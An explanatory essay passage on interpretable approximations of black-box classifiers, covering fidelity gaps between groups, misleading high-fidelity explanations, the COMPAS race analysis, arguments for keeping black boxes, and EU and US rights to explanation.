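Differences in fidelity between groups vary too much across datasets to support a general rule. On the bar exam data, if the additive model's average fidelity were 90%, its fidelity for the worst-served group would be 76.5%. On the reoffending data, fidelity for the two racial groups differed by at most 2.4 points. The bar exam gap may be somewhat overstated, since the test set had about 2,000 people in five groups. The smallest groups may have had too few members for precise scores, and the lowest of five noisy scores tends to be too low.

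An approximation can be least faithful for the majority group. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points, but the lower of the two was only 6.9 points below the average. The sex with lower fidelity must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the people.

Attempts to narrow the fidelity gaps between groups had mixed results. Giving extra weight to cases that a first model got wrong reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four data sets. Training the trees on equal numbers of cases from each group made little difference on most of the data sets. Retraining the bar exam network to treat racial groups more equally cut the tree's average gap from 7.4 points to 0.8 but made the network less accurate.

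It is unclear how much these gaps affect decisions. In a simulation of law school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues found that larger gaps in fidelity led to larger gaps in the accuracy of an admissions officer's decisions. They took their assumptions about how explanations influence people from a study of a different task, and say that only studies of real decisions can confirm the result.

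An analyst who wants to show that disagreement is at most 1% in each of five groups needs about 300 test cases per group, with no disagreements. If a group has only 40 cases, even perfect agreement is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to 7%.

### A black box that is simple enough

Some black boxes are too complicated for any readable approximation of a given kind. One example is the rule that gives "yes" when an odd number of ten coin flips come up heads. A tree with fewer than ten levels leaves at least one flip unchecked on every path, so it matches the rule only half the time, as short rule lists do. A tree with ten levels can match it every time but needs 1,024 endpoints.

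Yet this black box is easy to explain in words, since it predicts "yes" whenever the number of heads is odd. It would also be very simple by Rao's measure, because a short program can compute it. So when a tree has low fidelity, another kind of readable model may still work.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out when small trees can approximate a classifier. They assume that each split in the tree uses a test from some simple class, such as "is this feature above a threshold?" For any classifier and any such class of tests, exactly one of three statements is true. Take a black box that predicts "yes" for points inside a circle:

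- **For some populations, no tree comes close.** This happens if the tests can use only a point's height. A tree then can't separate a point inside the circle from one outside it at the same height.
- **A close enough tree always exists, but it may have to be very deep.** This happens if the tests can use straight lines at any angle. The more the cases crowd around the edge of the circle, the more lines the tree needs, and no limit on depth holds for every population.
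- **A fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of fidelity.** This happens if no cases fall in a narrow band around the circle. A polygon with a fixed number of sides then fits inside the band and separates the two classes.

No fourth type exists in which the required depth grows steadily as people demand higher fidelity. But a tree of fixed depth can still be too deep to read. The coin-flip example belongs to the third type, with a depth of ten. Bressan and colleagues prove that these trees exist but don't address how to find them.

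Boix-Adserà argues that we shouldn't expect to turn an arbitrary neural network into a useful simpler model, so success must depend on some structure in the trained network. One candidate is the linear representation property, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal activity gives the value of each important feature. Suppose a network's outputs match a small decision tree, and this property holds for the conditions along every path of the tree. Boix-Adserà proves that an algorithm can then recover the tree efficiently, at least when the inputs are evenly distributed yes/no features. For other distributions, the bound on running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

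The algorithm recovered trees from networks that had been trained to learn trees. A network trained on hospital records may compute something quite different from a tree. The method uses the network's internal activity as well as its outputs, which gives some evidence about how the network works. But a network can represent a condition internally without using it to make predictions.

An analyst can fit trees of increasing size and measure each one's fidelity on fresh cases. If fidelity is still only 80% at the largest size people can read, either the black box is too complicated for that kind of tree or the algorithm has failed to find a good one. A local approximation may do better. Rao shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in their own region. In the coin-flip example, once eight flips are fixed, a tree with four endpoints matches the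 black box exactly. But the right tree depends on those eight flips, so applying it to everyone would be a mistake.

Rao also concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error together. Some models may still be simple enough to explain. A regulator could set a maximum rate of disagreement for a particular population and reject any black box whose owner can't produce a readable approximation within that limit.

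### The same features

An approximation can pass all these tests and still be wrong about what the black box relies on. Bastani and colleagues write that a good enough approximation "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model", while *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) presents a tree that copies a network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". The second description is safer, because fidelity measures only whether the two models' outputs match.

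Suppose everyone in a county's group A lives north of a river, and everyone in its group B lives south of it. A black box labels defendants "risky" for belonging to group B, while an approximation labels them "risky" for living south of the river.

| Defendant | Black box (uses group) | Approximation (uses address) | Exists in the county? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | not risky | not risky | yes |
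| Group B, south | risky | risky | yes |
| Group A, south | not risky | risky | no |
| Group B, north | risky | not risky | no |

The approximation has 100% fidelity on any sample of residents. But someone from group B who read it and moved north would wrongly expect a better rating, because the black box would still label them "risky". A judge who read the approximation would not learn that the black box uses group membership.

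Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, use a similar example to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Two features are always equal, but users find one acceptable and want to prohibit the other. The black box uses the prohibited feature, while the explanation uses the acceptable one.

They also prove a version for features that are not perfectly correlated. It depends on three quantities:

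- L, the share of cases on which the best approximation of any kind disagrees with the black box;
- r, the share on which the best black box that users would find acceptable disagrees with the original;
- a, the fidelity lost when an approximation of that acceptable black box must itself use acceptable features.

An approximation that looks acceptable then exists and disagrees with the original black box on at most

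L + 2r + a

of cases. The proof applies the same inequality as the one linking accuracy and fidelity. The term r appears twice because the argument goes from the original black box to the acceptable one and back. With L = 2%, r = 1% and a = 1%, the limit is 5%. Anyone who accepts 95% fidelity could then approve a black box that they would reject if they saw how it worked. The better other features predict race, the less fidelity an approximation loses by leaving race out, so high fidelity can't show that a black box ignores race.

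To test whether such explanations mislead people, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, and it was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants directly. Each of 41 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions saw either the real rules or one of three approximations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

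| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Approximation with race and gender, and with past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Approximation without any of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Approximation without race or gender, but with past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the last approximation (88%) as after seeing the real rules (9.1%). The ratio is imprecise because each group had only about ten people. If 9.1% means one person in 11, one more trusting participant in that group would have cut the ratio to about 5. But the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed only correlations. All three approximations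 had similar fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the difference in trust.

In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this approach solves the problem, but being able to ask about race is clearly an advantage.

Anyone who can run the black box can test the approximation more directly by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. In the river example, an inspector could enter an invented defendant from group B who lives in the north. The black box would classify the defendant as "risky" and the approximation as "not risky", which would expose the difference. But a black box may behave strangely on combinations of features that never occurred in its training data, and the test is impossible if the owner releases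 only past scores.

### COMPAS and race

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County. The regression used race, gender, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years to predict whether COMPAS had rated them medium or high risk instead of low. The reporters concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for the other factors.

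The 45% follows from the published weights. The baseline is a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend. His total of −1.526 corresponds to a 17.9% chance of a higher score. Adding the weight for being Black, 0.477, raises the chance to 25.9%, a 45% increase. The increase varies between defendants. With five prior offences, the chance rises from 45.5% to 57.3%, a 26% increase.

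In its news article, ProPublica wrote that its regression "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Rudin objects that the regression only approximates COMPAS, and that the reporters should not have assumed COMPAS uses the same features.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS, whose documentation describes a weighted sum in which the score falls linearly with age. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. These lowest scores fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that, so the relationship was not linear. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so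 a regression that models age wrongly may attribute part of the effect of age to race.

They then subtracted this age effect and used four algorithms to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as a feature. Including race reduced the typical error by only 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers therefore suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify this.

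Rudin and colleagues write that ProPublica used a linear term for age, but ProPublica's published regression uses three age groups, so the age effect doesn't have to be linear. A weaker form of the objection is still reasonable. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the age effect falls by about 0.7 between ages 26 and 44, more than the typical error of their models, while ProPublica's regression assigns everyone in that range the same age effect. If Black defendants in the group were younger than white ones, the race coefficient would include some of the effect of age.

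Their own test has a similar limitation. If other features carry most of the information in race, adding race will barely improve the predictions, whether or not COMPAS uses it. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. Without using race itself, COMPAS could give Black defendants higher scores through questions such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage.

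The regression is therefore reasonable evidence of a disparity between defendants who were similar in the recorded ways, but not of its cause, so the phrase "isolated the effect of race" is an overstatement. ProPublica said the regression was meant to test for racial disparities. It can't describe how COMPAS works, because it includes offences that people committed after COMPAS had scored them. ProPublica also didn't report how often the regression matched COMPAS, so readers can't judge its fidelity.

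Another of ProPublica's findings did not depend on an approximation of COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure. This disagreement is about what counts as fair, so a better approximation of COMPAS wouldn't settle it.

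An analyst who can't run the black box can at least avoid relying on one approximation. Fisher and others, cited by Rudin and colleagues, considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend most and least on race. If the range is wide, the analyst can't tell from the scores alone how much COMPAS relies on race.

### What to report beside an approximation

Anyone who publishes an approximation should give readers enough information to check it. The next table is a checklist, with invented figures for a seven-rule list that approximates a hospital's readmission model.

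| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | A summary of the model's predictions |
| Population | 2,000 real patients discharged from one hospital in the first half of the year, none used to build the list |
| Disagreements | 120 of 2,000, or 6% (95% interval: 5% to 7%) |
| Disagreements by group | 30 of 1,200 patients under 65 (2.5%) and 90 of 800 older patients (11.3%) |
| Direction | In 100 of the 120 cases, the model predicts return and the list does not |
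| Accuracy | Model 84%, list 82%; when they disagreed, the model was right 80 times and the list 40 times |
| Fidelity at other sizes | 88% with three rules, 95% with twenty |
| Features | The model uses 60, the list uses 4 |
| Effect of changing one feature | Changing only the home district reversed 35 of the model's 500 test predictions; the list doesn't use home district |
| Other approximations | Of 20 lists with nearly the same fidelity, 12 use missed appointments and 9 use age |

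With these results, staff could use the list to predict what the model will do for patients under 65. They should not rely on it for older patients or tell patients of any age that the list's rules are the model's reasons. The hospital should also find out why the model uses home district, and consider whether the model's 2-point accuracy lead is worth keeping.

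## When there is reason to keep the black box

A hospital whose black box is 2 percentage points more accurate than its best rule list has an obvious reason to keep the black box. People also defend black boxes because readable models may not help the people who use them, simple rules can treat disadvantaged groups worse, and companies want to protect their secrets and income.

### When accuracy saves lives

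Even a small gap in accuracy can matter greatly. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people for a disease that 1,000 of them have. If a black box finds 90% of the cases and a readable model finds 85%, with the same number of false alarms, the readable model misses 50 more sick people.

Some medical ethicists argue that hospitals shouldn't accept those missed cases for the sake of an explanation, because doctors don't demand one from their other tools. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood, but they trust both drugs because they work. Relying on plausible explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked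 as well. On this view, hospitals should judge a classifier by careful testing, whether or not anyone can follow how it works.

The comparison with drugs sets a high standard, though. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while researchers usually test classifiers on stored records. A classifier's performance also depends on how each hospital collects its data, whereas a drug is the same substance everywhere. Rudin describes a neural network that picked up the word "portable" on x-ray images, which identified the type of x-ray machine and was unrelated to the medical content.

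Such a word can still predict illness, because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Suppose 50 of 100 patients at one hospital have portable x-rays, and 40 of these have pneumonia, compared with 5 of the other 50. A network that used only the word would classify 85 of the 100 patients correctly. At a second hospital with the same rate of pneumonia, where everyone has a portable x-ray, it would predict pneumonia for all 100 patients and classify only 45 correctly.

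Testing the network on more patients from the first hospital wouldn't expose this fault, but testing it at the second hospital would. Defenders of black boxes can reply that hospitals should test a model wherever they use it, and again whenever equipment or treatment changes. That is good advice for any model, but testing reveals a fault only after someone has collected the right cases. Rudin argues that a readable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have exposed the problem. But the researchers who built the network did notice it, so the case supports inspecting models more than banning black boxes.

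People can also misread a readable model. In a study of pneumonia, a model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. They survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk might send these patients home. A black box could contain the same pattern, and the doctor would have no chance to question it.

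Readability also helps when staff have information that the model doesn't use. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not know this. With a rule list, they could see that the model doesn't use the charge.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring readable models in medicine is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the readable one, since predictions help patients only if doctors act on them. In the screening example, suppose doctors act on 70% of the black box's correct warnings and 80% of the readable model's. The black box then leads to treatment for 630 sick people and the readable model for 680. This reply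 depends on doctors being more willing to follow readable models, and the best-known experiments on the question, which tested laypeople, found no such effect.

### Whether readable models help their users

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some of them saw its formula:

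price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Others saw only which features the model used and what it predicted. The researchers also varied whether the model used these two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants on average.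 The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

To test whether people caught the model's mistakes, the researchers included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives it a price of $1,516,000, $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't.

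| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people follow the clear model more closely? | Did they catch its large mistakes as often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | No | No, less often |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No | No, less often |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No | Yes |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Less often without the warning, about as often with it |

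The last column summarises how far people's estimates moved away from the model's mistaken price. In the experiments that found a disadvantage for people with the formula, it was modest, about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations judging from the published statistics. At that size, a randomly chosen person without the formula would move further from the mistaken price than a randomly chosen person with it roughly 55% to 60% of the time.

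The researchers suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The third and fourth experiments support this idea, since the disadvantage disappeared when people studied each apartment first or saw a warning. The third experiment also measured how much people changed their minds:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

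Someone who changes an estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. It also did not differ significantly when the researchers described the black box as a human expert.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. This fits Lipton's warning that a model can be open to inspection but too long to use. A list of 20 rules might confuse its users in the same way.

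These results are good evidence against assuming that a visible formula helps the people who see it. They are weaker evidence for keeping a black box, because people with the two-feature formula estimated ordinary prices about as well as people with a black box. The participants were also laypeople using a weighted sum, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the results might differ for doctors or judges, or for decision trees and rule lists. Research on those models has mostly measured whether people understand them, not whether they make better decisions. Some of the newest work, such as Singh and colleagues' in 2026, tests whether a language model understands the description, which doesn't show whether people make better decisions either.

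A readable model helped the researchers themselves, who thought of the three-bathroom test because they could see that the formula put too high a price on bathrooms. Someone who audits a model needs its details more than someone who uses it 50 times a day. A hospital could therefore choose a readable model, give auditors all its rules, and show nurses the rules only on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details this way, but they didn't test the idea.

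### When simplicity costs fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying can make decisions less accurate and less fair to a disadvantaged group, although people often expect simple rules to be fairer because anyone can check them. In their model, a simple rule groups people who differ and gives them all the group's average score. They measure efficiency by the average quality of the people admitted, and equity by the share who come from the disadvantaged group.

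One of their illustrations is a college that stops reading essays. Here it is with invented numbers for 200 applicants who are otherwise alike:

| Essay | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 30 | 90% |
| Weak | 40 | 70 | 50% |

Without essays, every applicant gets the same score, 68%. The next table shows what happens if the college has 100 places.

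| Admission rule | Average chance of graduating | Share of places for disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and choose at random | 68% | 50% |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then choose at random | 72% | 59% |
| Ignore essays and admit the advantaged group first | 74% | 0% |
| Admit everyone with a strong essay, then choose at random | 86% | 36% |

The second row illustrates the paper's main theorem. For every simple rule, some other rule does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number. The college loses by ignoring essays because disadvantaged applicants with strong essays can't show their ability.

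The third row illustrates another theorem. If a rule ignores group membership and gives the same score to people of different quality, adding group membership makes it more efficient but less equitable. A college that reads essays and cares only about graduation has no reason to consider an applicant's group, since applicants with strong essays have a 90% chance of graduating in either group. If the college ignores essays, group membership provides some of the missing information, because advantaged applicants graduate 74% of the time and disadvantaged applicants 62%.

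Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. They cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who couldn't see a record relied more on race.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Once all the features are known, group membership makes no difference to a person's quality.
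- Whenever one kind of applicant is better than another, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people is higher for the better kind. In the example, it is 60/30 = 2 for strong essays and 40/70 = 0.57 for weak ones.
- Each group's score is its true average, so limited data cause no errors.
- Different sets of people never have exactly the same average by coincidence.

The results apply to any rule list that ignores group membership and puts people with different risks on the same line, as nearly every short list does. A short list is therefore not necessarily fair.

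But the theorems don't show that a black box would be fairer. The improved rule in the second row favours disadvantaged applicants over equally qualified ones, which the law may forbid for some groups. A black box trained only to predict graduation would act more like the rule in the last row, which raises the graduation rate but admits fewer disadvantaged applicants than choosing at random. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example, ranking people by their true quality is also less equitable than the simple rule for some numbers of places.

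The improved rule is also easy to read. It is a rule list with one rule, "admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first", and a last line for everyone else. It is more complex than ignoring essays, but applying it doesn't require a black box. An analyst who worries that a list is too short can look for people who do much better than the average for their line and test whether a rule for them is worth adding.

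### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Rudin sees the income that companies earn from secret models as a major obstacle to readable ones, and thinks only policy can remove this obstacle. She objects that such companies profit from predictions without being harmed by the mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares this to the credit rating agencies whose mistaken mortgage ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

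Secrecy also makes failures hard to investigate. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter. Its model rated the air good when several other models rated it dangerous and people found their cars covered in ash. Because the model was proprietary, outsiders couldn't find out why.

Secrecy also makes it harder to deal with data-entry mistakes, which would affect about 73% of COMPAS forms at the 1% error rate assumed earlier. A typing error could lead to different bail decisions for two otherwise identical defendants. Many mistakes won't change the decision, but a defendant who can't see how the score is calculated can't tell which ones would. Mistakes are this common because the model has many inputs, not because it is a black box, but even with a three-input black box, a defendant would find it hard to tell whether a mistake mattered.

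Some people defend secrecy because it stops applicants from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a model people can game is probably badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, the only way to raise it is to become more creditworthy. This argument holds for features that people can change only by improving, such as paying off debts. It is weaker when a feature is only a sign of the outcome. If a tax office announced that it audits expense claims above $10,000, cheats could avoid an audit by claiming $9,900, without becoming more honest. A tax office therefore has a better reason for secrecy than a court whose rule list uses age and past offences, which defendants can't change.

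Cost is a weaker reason to keep a black box than it was when Rudin wrote in 2018. Kumar and colleagues' rule-writing method, for example, costs a few cents per model. Staff still have to choose meaningful features and check the rules, but if they keep the black box, they should still check the data that go into it.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies could then sell black boxes only for tasks where no interpretable model performs as well. To replace the lost income, she suggests paying the creators of an interpretable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She admits that if regulators applied the ban too broadly, companies might stop working on problems where machine learning could help.

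Enforcing the ban would require a definition of "equally well". With 400 test cases, two models can differ by 3 percentage points by chance, so a company could attribute almost any small gap to either luck or a real advantage. Regulators would need to set an acceptable loss of accuracy and a minimum number of test cases. They would also have to decide what happens when someone finds an equally accurate rule list after a hospital has already bought a black box.

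Rudin's weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability. But a company that wants to sell its black box has little reason to build a good competitor. Rudin expects fear of criticism to encourage careful work. Outsiders can only criticize the comparison if they can repeat it, so the requirement would work better if companies also had to give independent researchers access to the data.

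### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the European Union a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

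The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, firms must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data the firm used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If a firm believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

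The ruling doesn't require a readable model, but the words "actually applied" suggest that an approximation isn't enough if it uses different features from the black box, even if its outputs always match. The court also said it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Rudin is sceptical of explanations of this kind, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and the explanation leaves out circumstances that aren't in the database.

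Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Again, an organisation can meet this duty without a readable model. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be designed transparently enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe a type of model either.

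The EU AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that a July amendment left this date unchanged. But the amendment postponed the main requirements for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

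Article 86 seems to fall under the general application date, so the right to an explanation should already apply. However, the amended text of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* also postpones the section that defines which systems count as high-risk. It is therefore uncertain whether someone refused a loan today can rely on Article 86, and a court may have to decide.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a federal rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must give the main reasons, which must accurately describe factors it considered, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. It doesn't have to explain how each factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. A lender can use a black box if it can identify the true reasons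 for each refusal.

| Rule or proposal | Decisions covered | What it demands | Must the model be readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Significant decisions made solely by automated processing | Which personal data the firm used, and how | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Serious decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
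| US credit rules | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific main reasons | No |
| Rudin's ban | Certain high-stakes decisions | No black box if a readable model does equally well | Yes, if one exists |
| Rudin's reporting duty | Decisions that use a new black box | The accuracy of readable alternatives | No |

None of these existing rules requires anyone to check whether a readable model would have been equally accurate. A lender that knows of a three-rule list as accurate as its black box can still use the black box without telling applicants or regulators that the list exists.
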